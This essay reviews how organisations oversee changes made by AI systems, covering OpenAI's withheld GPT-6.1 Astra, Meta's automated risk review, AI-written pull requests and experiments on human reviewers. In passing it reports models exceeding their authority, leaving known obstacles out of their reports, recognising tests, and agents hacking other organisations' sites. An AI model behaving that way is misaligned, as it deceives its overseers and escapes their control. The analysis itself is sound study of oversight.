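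OpenAI had reasons to release the model anyway. It was better at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help, and the company's annual developer conference was a day away. Jain also described a trade-off in which a model that always stays within its instructions may give up as soon as a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on this "laziness" but did not quite meet the company's bar for safety.

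The decision is consistent with OpenAI's promise in 2025 to let problems like deception block a release, but it is not clear that the promise led to it. In the preceding months OpenAI's agents had hacked into the AI company Hugging Face and gained access to other organisations' websites, so releasing a model that exceeded its authority would have been unusually embarrassing. The reviewers also had an easier case to make than the testers in 2025, who had only a feeling. The reviewers had a named problem and test results that were worse than the previous model's.

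The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It still had some of the problems that stopped GPT-6.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. The comparison is with the last released model, so GPT-6.2 Astra may still be more honest than the one OpenAI withheld. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, which makes its good results less reassuring.

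### Unforeseen or overruled

People often describe any harmful change as an unintended consequence. That hides the difference between a harm nobody identified beforehand and a warning that somebody raised and a decision-maker rejected. The six cases differ in what people are known to have said before the release:

| Case | Clearest known warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Care-management algorithm | None known | – |
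| GPT-4o update | Testers felt the model was slightly off | Decision-makers trusted the A/B test more |
| Robodebt | Lawyers advised that averaging was unlawful | The proposal to cabinet left it out |
| Meta's AI companions | Safety staff objected in writing | Disputed in court |
| Unreleased Meta chatbot | It failed red-teaming | Meta withheld it |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | It scored worse on honesty and scope | OpenAI withheld it |

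From what is publicly known, the care-management algorithm is the only clear example of an unforeseen harm. Even there, researchers had written about Black Americans' poorer access to care for decades, so someone could have foreseen it. The GPT-4o update is a mixed case, because OpenAI overruled its testers' unease but nobody in that review had identified the harm itself. In Robodebt, lawyers had put the legal problem in writing and officials knew of it, but cabinet apparently did not, so it may have looked unforeseen to ministers.

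These failures need different remedies. Comparing the care-management algorithm's scores with patients' health would have helped the patients it ranked too low. Giving safety staff a veto would not have helped them, because as far as anyone knows no one was objecting. With Robodebt, the lawyers had already found the fault, so better foresight would have added little. Their advice needed to reach the people deciding, and somebody needed the power to insist that they follow it.

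Overruling a warning can be the right decision. Almost every change has drawbacks, and if any objection could stop a release, a company would release very little. Jain's trade-off between staying in scope and finishing the job is real, and reasonable people could weigh the two differently. But a government agency isn't entitled to weigh a scheme's savings against its illegality.

The people who report a case also have an interest in how it is classified. An organisation will usually prefer to say that it missed a problem, because that sounds more forgivable than having been warned. OpenAI put "what we missed" in the title of its account, though it acknowledges in the text that its testers had noticed something. A plaintiff will prefer to say that managers knew. Documents from before the release are the best protection against both biases, unless one side chose which ones to show.

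### Hindsight bias

Once people know how something turned out, they tend to think it was more predictable than it was. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975 using accounts of little-known historical events, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who were told an outcome rated it as more likely than people who weren't, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

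Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) showed in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante* how knowing the outcome affects judgements of blame. One group had to decide whether a city should pay for a precaution against flooding, and 24% said yes. Another group had essentially the same information but also learned that the city had not taken the precaution and that a flood had followed. In that group, 57% found the city negligent.

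Readers of OpenAI's account, like the second group, know what happened, so they naturally take "slightly off" as a clear sign that the testers were right. Before the release, it could as easily have meant that the testers were used to the old style. OpenAI has not said how often its testers have similar doubts about updates that turn out to be fine. This objection applies much less to the Robodebt advice, because lawyers identified the specific fault and explained it before the scheme began.

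Recording reviewers' forecasts before a release helps here too. An investigator can also show the original evidence to people who don't know the outcome and ask what they would have done. No published account of these cases describes anyone trying this.

### Why published cases are mostly failures

The public hears about a change when it hurts enough people, but rarely when a reviewer prevents it. The withheld Meta chatbot became known through a lawsuit about Meta's other products, and GPT-6.1 Astra was newsworthy because its developer had been about to launch it. Most companies, like LinkedIn, have little reason to publicise such cases. Nobody can observe the effects of a release that was stopped, so it is also hard to prove that it would have done harm.

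Warnings that managers overruled without any bad result are even less visible, and this can badly distort the lessons people draw. Suppose a company makes 1,000 changes, of which 20 cause serious harm. Its testers have doubts about 100 of the changes, including 12 of the harmful ones:

| | Serious harm | No serious harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers had doubts | 12 | 88 | 100 |
| Testers had no doubts | 8 | 892 | 900 |
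| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The managers saw 100 warnings, 88 of which came to nothing. A journalist who investigates the 20 harmful changes will find that managers ignored a warning in 60% of them, which looks reckless. Case reports can at best reveal that 60%. To decide how seriously to take a tester's doubts, a company needs to know how many warnings come to nothing, and it can learn this only by keeping a record of every warning, including the groundless ones.

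The testers' doubts in this example are still useful. A change that worries them is about 13 times as likely to cause serious harm as one that doesn't (12% compared with 0.9%). If the company delayed all 100 worrying changes for further checks, and the checks caught every harmful one, it would prevent 12 serious harms and delay 88 changes unnecessarily. That is worthwhile if a serious harm is more than about seven times as bad as a delay. The GPT-4o update probably meets that condition easily. OpenAI could have spent a couple of weeks finding out what was bothering its testers before releasing the update in a product with around 500 million weekly users.

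## How changes are reviewed inside organisations

OpenAI's testers could raise doubts in a launch review, and LinkedIn's analysts bring theirs to a monthly meeting. Elsewhere it is often unclear who is responsible for questioning a change, or what happens when someone does. Researchers have studied this mainly by interviewing people who build AI systems. More recent studies cover software teams in which AI writes many of the changes and sometimes reviews them.

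### What practitioners say gets in the way

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people who worked on AI in industry. They asked which features of an organisation helped or hindered "responsible AI" work, meaning efforts to find and reduce harm from AI systems. Companies tended to act only when journalists or regulators put pressure on them. The work often went undone because people were unsure whose job it was, and the goals of individuals, their teams and the company conflicted.

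University researchers describe similar obstacles, even without a product to launch. In 2023 Kimberly Do, Rock Yuren Pang and colleagues published interviews with 20 computer scientists from various fields. The interviewees generally thought it important to consider the unintended consequences of their research but rarely did so, because they had no formal process for it and academic careers reward fast progress and publications.

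Interviews like these are a good way to learn how an obstacle works, but they can't measure how much harm it causes. People may also find it easier to blame deadlines than to admit that they never thought of a problem. Still, Bliss and colleagues' claim that incentives discourage foresight is more credible now that practitioners say the same.

Unclear ownership makes the other obstacles worse. An engineer at the job site may worry about the users whose alerts will stop. If nobody is responsible for those users, she has to persuade her colleagues to delay a release that counts towards their targets, and none of them has to answer her.

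### A harm assessment before the money

Applicants to a large AI grant programme at Stanford University can't receive their money until they have completed the university's Ethics and Society Review. They write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to other parts of the world, and commit to ways of reducing those risks. A panel of academics from different disciplines then works with them to improve the statement.

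Michael Bernstein and colleagues, who helped create the review, evaluated its first year in 2021. In their survey, 58% of participants felt the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The 95% confidence interval for the first figure is 37% to 77%, which corresponds to only about 26 respondents. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the range of people involved in planning the research, possible misuse, and who was represented in the data.

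The researchers apparently accepted the extra step willingly, which is encouraging because many people would expect them to resent it. But the survey doesn't show that the changed projects did less harm, and researchers who have just received a grant may judge the process that released it generously. A comparison group would have helped, since some projects would probably have changed without the review.

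The timing helps because researchers can still change a proposal easily. A company could similarly refuse to fund the development of a new rule until its team had explained who might lose from it. Stanford's process would be much harder to copy for the stream of small changes that follows, because a panel that can discuss a yearly round of grants can't discuss hundreds of experiments a day in the same way.

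### Meta's move to AI-run risk review

Meta carries out tens of thousands of risk and compliance reviews a year. Until 2025, people did almost all of its reviews of how new features might affect privacy, harm children or spread false information. Risk assessors had to approve an update before it could go out to all users, so they could stop a launch, which LinkedIn's review team apparently cannot do. Current and former employees said that a 2012 agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission made the privacy reviews compulsory.

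In May 2025 the US broadcaster NPR obtained internal Meta documents. *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported that the company would soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and in most cases get an "instant decision" from an AI system, which would list the risks and what the team had to do about them. The team itself would then verify that it had met those requirements before launching. People would still review some projects, such as those with new risks, but no longer by default. The product team would decide when to ask for human review.

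Meta was therefore going to replace most of the human assessors with an AI system and let the team that wanted to launch decide whether a person looked at the change at all. The second change may matter more. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that the company judged product teams partly on how quickly they launched. A team judged this way has a reason not to ask for a slower review, even if the AI system is excellent.

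A questionnaire, like a general checklist, can miss the important fact. Given only the job-site engineers' truthful answers, a human or AI reviewer might well call their alert rule low-risk. An AI reviewer could ask who will stop receiving alerts, but only if its designers had built it to question the team's description of a change.

Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle "novel and complex issues", and that it was auditing the automated decisions. The documents showed that the company was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Many changes in those areas are trivial, so this doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's reply, but it makes the definition of "low-risk" important. An internal announcement said that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep control of decisions about products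 and data in the European Union.

Several current and former employees objected. One former executive expected Meta to launch more with less scrutiny, and so to prevent fewer harms. Krieger thought automation could streamline reviews, but he warned that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". These people knew the process well, but most of them spoke anonymously, and at least one seems to have done the kind of work that Meta was automating. Katie Harbath, who had worked on public policy at Facebook for a decade, was more favourable, saying automation could reduce duplicated effort if people kept checking it.

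In *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (March 2026), Protti, Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products, writes that the company now uses AI to fill in documents, identify relevant legal requirements, and scan proposals and code for problems before testing begins. Protti claims that Meta finds risks earlier, applies its standards more consistently and gives experts more time for difficult cases. Earlier detection would be an advantage for the same reason that Stanford's timing is, but Protti gives no figures for the risks the system finds or misses, or for what happened to users.

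He also writes that in most cases AI makes a first pass and experts double-check for accuracy, whereas the documents NPR obtained described instant decisions without human review by default. Meta may have changed the process in the ten months between the two accounts. Or experts may double-check only a sample of decisions afterwards, which would fit Protti's statement that manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default".

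The difference matters because an audit can miss many mistakes. Suppose Meta automates 27,000 of its 30,000 yearly reviews. If auditors check a random 300 of the automated decisions and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 1%. That still allows up to about 270 wrongly approved changes a year, any one of which might affect millions of people. Auditors would learn more by checking extra decisions in areas such as youth safety, where a mistake would do the most damage.

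The documents from the New Mexico lawsuit bear on the dispute only indirectly. Meta released its AI companions under the older system despite its safety staff's objections, so it would be unfair to compare the new system with an ideal version of the old one. But the documents give no reason to think AI would have done better, since staff had already identified the risk.

Meta could test its claim by giving the same proposals to human assessors and to the AI system, without letting either see the other's answers. The test should include past changes whose harms are now known, described using only what was known before launch. If the AI system found as many of those harms as the assessors did, the critics' main objection would be much weaker. The problem of who decides when to involve a person would remain.

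### A company where AI wrote most of the changes

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about automated review at another company, a mid-sized business that sells customer-support software and has several hundred engineers. The company's developers submit each code change as a pull request, which a colleague normally reads before someone merges it into the product. This is a form of change review, although many pull requests are minor repairs rather than design decisions.

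In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers, none of whom worked for the company, analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI had written about 90% of pull requests, according to the company's own labels. Active developers submitted an average of 44.3 a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, counting only the 564 who had been active for at least three months.

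AI probably didn't cause all of this increase, because the company did not assign the tools at random and the most productive developers tended to adopt them first. He and his co-authors compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month, and their main estimate is a 1.46-fold gain at the level of AI use in April 2026. Two other methods gave average gains of only about 14% and 18%, neither significant at the 5% level, although the researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use.

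Reviewers had far more to read. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

Percentages hide how much the amount of unreviewed code grew. Here is roughly what they imply for every 100 pull requests the company used to handle:

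| Human review | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| With a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| None | 11 | 99 |
| Total pull requests | 100 | 310 |

People commented on more pull requests overall than before. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before. An approval without comment may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong or just a quick click, and the records don't show which. The number of pull requests merged without any recorded human review rose about ninefold.

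### What flat reverts show

He and colleagues looked for signs that quality had suffered. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which the researchers call essentially flat, although the share left unmerged rose from 9% to 15%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, usually because it caused trouble, declined slightly as a share of all pull requests. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to start a bug fix in the same part of the codebase than to start a new feature there.

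These results are good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. If the company had started releasing large amounts of code that visibly failed, its engineers would have had to undo more of it. The merge rate is much weaker evidence, because it would also be high if reviewers approved everything.

The number of reverts can also grow while their share of changes stays flat. If 1% of changes need undoing, a company that makes 1,000 changes has 10 reverts and one that makes 3,100 has 31. The number matters more than the share to the people affected. At this company, reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times, more slowly than pull requests. Bug fixes per developer rose by 2.6 times, but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or new because they had no records of the original faults.

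Reverts also depend on somebody noticing a problem and tracing it to a particular change. He and his co-authors acknowledge that they didn't measure incidents, hidden defects or how hard the code will be to maintain. Harm to users may be even less visible. The job site's alert rule would run as its engineers intended, so nobody would revert it, and the 9,000 missing applicants would not appear in the company's measures of code quality.

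We also can't conclude that automated reviewers are as good as human ones. They may be, but it may also be that human reviewers never caught many of the faults that lead to reverts, or that the code improved while the review got worse. The company could separate these explanations by planting the same errors in pull requests for both kinds of reviewer.

Review is similarly uneven in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined about 33,600 pull requests by AI agents in popular projects and found no recorded review for 61% of them, though someone may have read them without leaving a record. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that developers merged agents' pull requests faster on average than human ones, perhaps because agents often got simpler tasks such as updating documentation. Yet pull requests from four of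 the five agents drew more comments. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code. Reviewing this code may therefore take more work, which would make it harder to keep up with the volume.

### Shortcuts that developers use

Counts of reviews don't show what reviewers do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers who regularly used agents, which are AI systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted about an hour each. The researchers worked at Microsoft, and so did 12 of the developers, because people at other companies were often reluctant to discuss confidential work.

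The developers did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They listed files it must not delete, agreed a plan with it and divided large tasks into small ones. They rarely watched it work. They found it hard to review the result afterwards because they hadn't written the code and there was so much of it. If they asked the agent to fix one thing, it might change others, so they felt they had to review everything again.

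To cope, many of them took shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable description of what it had done.
- They treated code that passed its tests as correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's summary for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

One developer released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He said he had reviewed every line and that the lines "looked legit". But someone who doesn't know a language well can read every line and still not know whether the code is right. Another developer insisted on understanding each line of serious software because colleagues relied on him to explain how it worked.

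Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness. Reading only the plan is a poor way to find coding mistakes, but it may be the best way to find bad design decisions. A reviewer who read the plan for the job-alert rule would learn that some users will no longer get alerts, while one who read the code might see only a comparison between a score and a threshold. The shortcut fails if the agent departs from the plan or makes an important choice that the plan left open, and one developer complained that agents did this.

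We can't tell from the interviews how common any of this is. The interviewees were experienced people at well-funded companies who mostly gave agents small tasks, and agents have become much more capable since. The interviewees also described their own habits, and people may not notice when they stop checking carefully.

### Confident reviewers who missed the defect

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what 36 people, most of them intermediate programmers, missed while completing six short Python programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two tasks the agent's code was correct, and in two it failed a built-in check with a message that explained the problem. In the other two it contained a silent defect, which passed the check but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that the check covered only basic functions.

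Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (about 39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they failed as when they succeeded, so a manager who asks reviewers how sure they are will learn little about whether they have missed something.

Most participants did try to check. In one task the agent had to work out a customer's balance, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again would not necessarily reveal this. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would see that the balance wasn't zero. The researchers traced how far people got:

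| What participants did | Tasks out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the compulsory test | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They most often failed by checking something irrelevant, which fits Boyarskaya et al.'s complaint about general checklists. Asking the agent to "check the code" felt like a review but often tested nothing in particular. In five tasks, participants had the evidence but didn't see what it meant, so more information would not have been enough.

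Experience with Python seemed to help. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely did. Participants took nearly twice as long on the tasks in which they caught the defect, but they must have spent some of that extra time fixing it, so this doesn't show that slower reviewers catch more.

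Ratings of thoroughness were more informative than ratings of confidence. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking as more thorough for the one they caught. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding the defect may have made them feel they had been more thorough.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, so the difference could easily shrink in a bigger study.

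The 39% catch rate is not a good estimate for a real company. The rate varied from 8% to 75% between tasks, and the researchers chose which defects to plant. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, which should have given participants more reason than usual to be suspicious, but nothing serious depended on the results. One participant said he would have checked more carefully if the stakes had been higher. The gap between participants' confidence and their success probably generalises better than the catch rate, since it appeared in both halves of the experiment, even after participants had seen their results from the first half.

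### Whether overseeing agents makes people worse at it

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) is about what happens to reviewers over months or years. It is a position paper and does not report an experiment. Its evidence includes the interviews with the 17 developers, which Passi helped conduct.

Mitchell and her co-authors argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", extending Bainbridge's point about fading skills. Agents also produce plans, explanations and results faster than people can examine them, and repeatedly ask for permission to continue, so users get tired and approve without reading.

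Mitchell and her co-authors also suggest that a feedback loop could develop. Developers may treat a user's approval as a sign that the agent did well and train the next version to win more approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which will make careful review even less likely. OpenAI's trouble with thumbs-up ratings shows that training on users' approval can go wrong in roughly this way, though it isn't evidence that reviewers' fatigue was a cause.

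Mitchell and colleagues argue that people may not adapt to overseeing AI agents as they learned to judge search results, because a search engine returns pages for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise while a long plan unfolds. They also doubt that people can adapt as quickly as agents change. Better explanations would not solve the problem, they argue, because explanations can be wrong or make people too trusting, and no interface can fix a reviewer's exhaustion.

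The experiment with 36 programmers partly supports the objection. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first half and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. Some of that gain may have come from practice or suspecting a trap, but it suggests that people can improve quickly when someone tells them what they missed, which rarely happens in ordinary work. Frequent users of agents were also no worse at finding defects, although the sample could be too small to reveal a real decline.

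Mitchell and her co-authors recommend several remedies that would be useful even if their claims about lasting damage to skills are wrong. Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Managers could plant errors, rotate staff, enforce breaks and have people regularly do the work without AI. They could also stop rewarding reviewers for volume and make sure nobody is responsible for approving a change they benefit from. Meta's product teams would fail that last condition whenever they decide their own change needs no human review. Mitchell and her co-authors warn that monitoring reviewers can turn into workplace surveillance, and that staff may work to improve the measurements instead of the reviews.

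An organisation choosing between these remedies needs to know whether its reviewers are overloaded or have lost the ability to judge the work. Overload alone could explain why approvals without comment doubled at He and his colleagues' company. A company that uses seeded errors to test the effect of workload could also give one group of reviewers regular practice without AI. If a lighter workload alone restored the catch rate within days, the reviewers probably had not lost their skill.

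## Controlled experiments on people reviewing automated decisions

In an experiment, researchers usually know which recommendations are wrong because they planted the errors. They can therefore calculate how often reviewers catch errors (the catch rate) and how often they override correct recommendations (the false override rate). An organisation's records show how often its reviewers approved something, but rarely how often they should have objected. Researchers can also change one thing at a time, such as adding a warning, and see whether people catch more errors. Nearly all of these experiments are about case review.

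In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Compared with the better of the two, the combination tended to do worse in decision tasks and when the AI was better at the task than the people, and to do better when the people were better than the AI. The accuracy formula predicts this, since a reviewer who is worse than the system has few errors to correct and many correct decisions to spoil.

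### Reviewers who rejected good and bad advice alike

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest experiments on professionals, run by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. In it, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to pay back. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants, with their gender, age, nationality, education, income and interview score, and picked one from each pair. The researchers paid each professional according to how one of their chosen applicants had performed.

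About a third of the professionals chose without AI, and the rest saw recommendations from one of two AI systems. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and it favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The "fair" AI used neither. The researchers told people which system they had, so the planted fault was a design decision that reviewers knew about.

The Commission's summaries of the study give conflicting impressions. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit behind the study, wrote that people had "largely ignored AI advice". Its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) emphasised that people were "just as likely to follow advice" from either AI. The full report shows how both can be true. Even for the AI's strongest recommendations, people chose the recommended applicant only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance, and they followed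 the fair AI no more often than the generic one. If the people who ignored the AI agreed with it half the time by chance, its advice determined only about one choice in ten.

The professionals would have earned more by always following the AI:

| Average result | No AI | Chosen with fair AI | Recommended by fair AI | Chosen with generic AI | Recommended by generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repaid per 100 lent | 109.1 | 107.2 | 114.9 | 109.8 | 119.8 |
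| Sums done by person hired | 59.1 | 59.9 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 64.8 |

Without AI, their choices were not significantly better than picking applicants at random, and AI did not improve them. The table may exaggerate how much they lost, because the researchers trained and tested the AI on the same applicants. The fair AI could have helped only a little in the hiring task, since the average applicant did about 61 sums. Following the discriminatory AI also paid more, which gave people a financial reason to accept its bias.

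An AI that people mostly ignore can still do harm. Suppose reviewers make 1,000 choices between a man and a woman who are equally attractive candidates, and the AI always strongly recommends the man. If the reviewers follow the recommendation 55% of the time, they choose 550 men and 450 women. In the experiment, the generic AI shifted choices towards Germans and away from Italians.

The effect on gender bias is less clear. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a shorter conference paper by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic AI turned this into discrimination against women. The detailed results in the full report show only a reduced preference for women, with a reversal among male professionals. The fair AI removed the gender preference, but German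 professionals who used it were still biased against Italians.

Gaudeul and her co-authors call the professionals' behaviour algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. The professionals rejected useful advice about as readily as discriminatory advice, so they were not filtering out the bias. A manager who saw only the override rate might wrongly credit them with independence.

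Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) report in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that radiologists also give AI predictions too little weight. In their experiment, AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, whereas contextual information that the AI lacked did. They also found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own information as independent, which can make people too confident. Suppose a shadow on an X-ray leads a radiologist to judge a disease 80% likely, and the AI also predicts 80%. If the two judgements were based on independent evidence and the disease had been 50% likely beforehand, the combined probability would be 94%. If the AI's prediction is based on the same shadow, it adds very little evidence, and the probability should stay close to 80%.

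People who are good at catching errors can still reject too many correct decisions. The untrained reviewers whom Edakoth and colleagues tested caught about 80% of the face recognition systems' false matches at the strictest setting, but they accepted only 67% of the true matches. At those rates, review raises accuracy only if more than about 29% of the system's matches are wrong. If 1% of 10,000 matches were wrong, reviewers would catch about 80 of the 100 false ones and reject nearly 3,300 true ones. Reviewers in a real workplace would probably reject fewer true matches, because the researchers chose the true matches that the systems had found least similar, and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. Nine of the 12 pairs each person saw also showed different people, which may have made them more inclined to answer "different". Rejecting many true matches could still be acceptable if it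 leads only to a second check, while a missed false match could lead to a wrongful arrest.

At the strictest setting, the share of false matches that reviewers missed varied nearly twofold between the four commercial systems, although they were about equally accurate. An organisation that compares only error rates could therefore choose a system whose mistakes are unusually hard for reviewers to spot.

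### When each recommendation looks reasonable

In 2025 Aylin Caliskan and colleagues at the University of Washington published an experiment on racial bias in hiring. They asked 528 people to choose candidates for 16 occupations using résumés and simulated AI recommendations. The candidates' names and memberships suggested that they were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian, but the quality of the résumés did not depend on race. The researchers planted a racial preference in some of the AI recommendations. People chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an AI without this preference. When the AI favoured one group, people favoured the same group up to 90% of the time.

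The two percentages aren't comparable, although this result seems to contradict the Commission's experiment. The 90% is the highest figure, for conditions in which the AI was strongly biased, and people made their choices differently in the two studies. More importantly, someone choosing between equally good résumés has no strong reason to reject a recommendation. Each choice is defensible on its own, and the bias appears only when somebody counts how often each group is chosen. Telling reviewers to read each résumé more carefully would therefore probably not have helped much. They were in a similar position to the doctors who worked with the care-management algorithm.

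HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that bias fell by 13% when people first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly they link certain groups with certain ideas. The researchers themselves claimed only that people became up to 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit stereotypes about race and job status. Even with this improvement, most of the AI's influence would remain.

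### Errors in plain sight

Teachers reviewing a wrong mark have a much better chance of catching the error, because they can see the student's work. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece each reviewed one exercise already marked 5 out of 10. They had a list showing which of the student's five answers were right. Half of the teachers reviewed an exercise with four right answers, which deserved 8, so the mark was too harsh. The others reviewed one with only one right answer, which deserved 2, so the mark was too lenient. The researchers told each teacher, at random, that the mark came from either a colleague or an AI system.

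Teachers corrected an overly harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague, but the label made no significant difference when the mark was too lenient. When the harsh mark was a 5, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the correct mark if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. Leaving the 5 unchanged would have put them 3 points away, so both groups made large corrections but stopped well short of the correct mark.

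Goulas and his co-authors report that the AI label made the gap 22% larger. That figure comes from a regression estimate of 0.30 points, which presumably adjusts for differences between the teachers. The simple difference between the two averages is 0.20 points, or about 14%. Either way, a student would lose a fraction of a mark, which might matter to someone just below a cut-off. Every teacher saw a wrong mark, so the comparison shows only the effect of the label, not how teachers would have graded the work without that mark.

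The explanation for the effect is less certain. The researchers attribute more than half of it to how teachers saw the AI's ability and responsibility. But on average teachers rated the supposed AI less favourably than the supposed colleague, even for harsh marks. They also gave these ratings after grading the work, so some may have adjusted their opinion of the source to justify their decisions. Deference to the AI was strongest among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology, the people a school might well choose to supervise an AI grader.

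Checking data is another task where the evidence is available to the reviewer. In *Bias in the Loop*, published in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, researchers showed tables from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions to 2,784 people and asked whether an AI had extracted the right figures. Participants could accept each figure or flag it as wrong, but the researchers required some to type in the correct figure whenever they flagged an error. These participants made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures.

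This small change to the form makes agreeing with the AI quicker than disagreeing, though a company might introduce it for a sensible reason, such as wanting a usable correction. The difference would presumably affect reviewers with a quota even more. A company could separate the two steps by letting the reviewer flag the figure with one click and asking somebody else to correct it.

People's attitudes predicted their performance better than their age or other demographic characteristics did. Among participants who had answered a survey about AI a week earlier, those who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall. Their overall accuracy matters because a sceptic could catch more errors by flagging everything. The researchers measured these attitudes but did not change them, so the result doesn't show that a company should make its reviewers more sceptical. Sceptics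 may also be more careful in general.

### Warnings about AI error

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning makes people more careful. They asked participants to imagine they were doctors diagnosing an invented disease by deciding whether dark or light cells were more common in pictures of tissue. An AI advised them on 60 samples and was wrong on ten, all of the same type, with the colours split 60 to 40. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI.

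In the first experiment, with 175 university students, the researchers told one group that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another that 80% were correct, and a third nothing about its accuracy. In the second, with 198 people online, everyone read that AI can help to reduce human error, and half also read that AI can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misclassified the type of sample on which the AI was wrong:

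| What people were told | Errors with the AI | Errors after it was gone |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: 80% correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: nothing | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |

The general warning cut errors by almost half, and neither kind of message noticeably increased errors on the samples where the AI was right. This makes the general warning a strong remedy, and adding it takes almost no effort.

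The evidence that a warning's exact wording matters is weaker. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the AI's errors is better than emphasising its accuracy, but the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not statistically significant. The "20% wrong" group did significantly better than the uninformed group only in the second half of the trials with the AI. In both experiments, the researchers later tested whether people would extend the AI's bias to unfamiliar cases by having them classify new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. Warnings had no significant effect on these classifications.

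A third experiment, with 243 people, added a group that worked without AI throughout. The warning gave some protection, but people who had AI advice still made more errors than people who had none. The AI was worse at the task than the people it advised.

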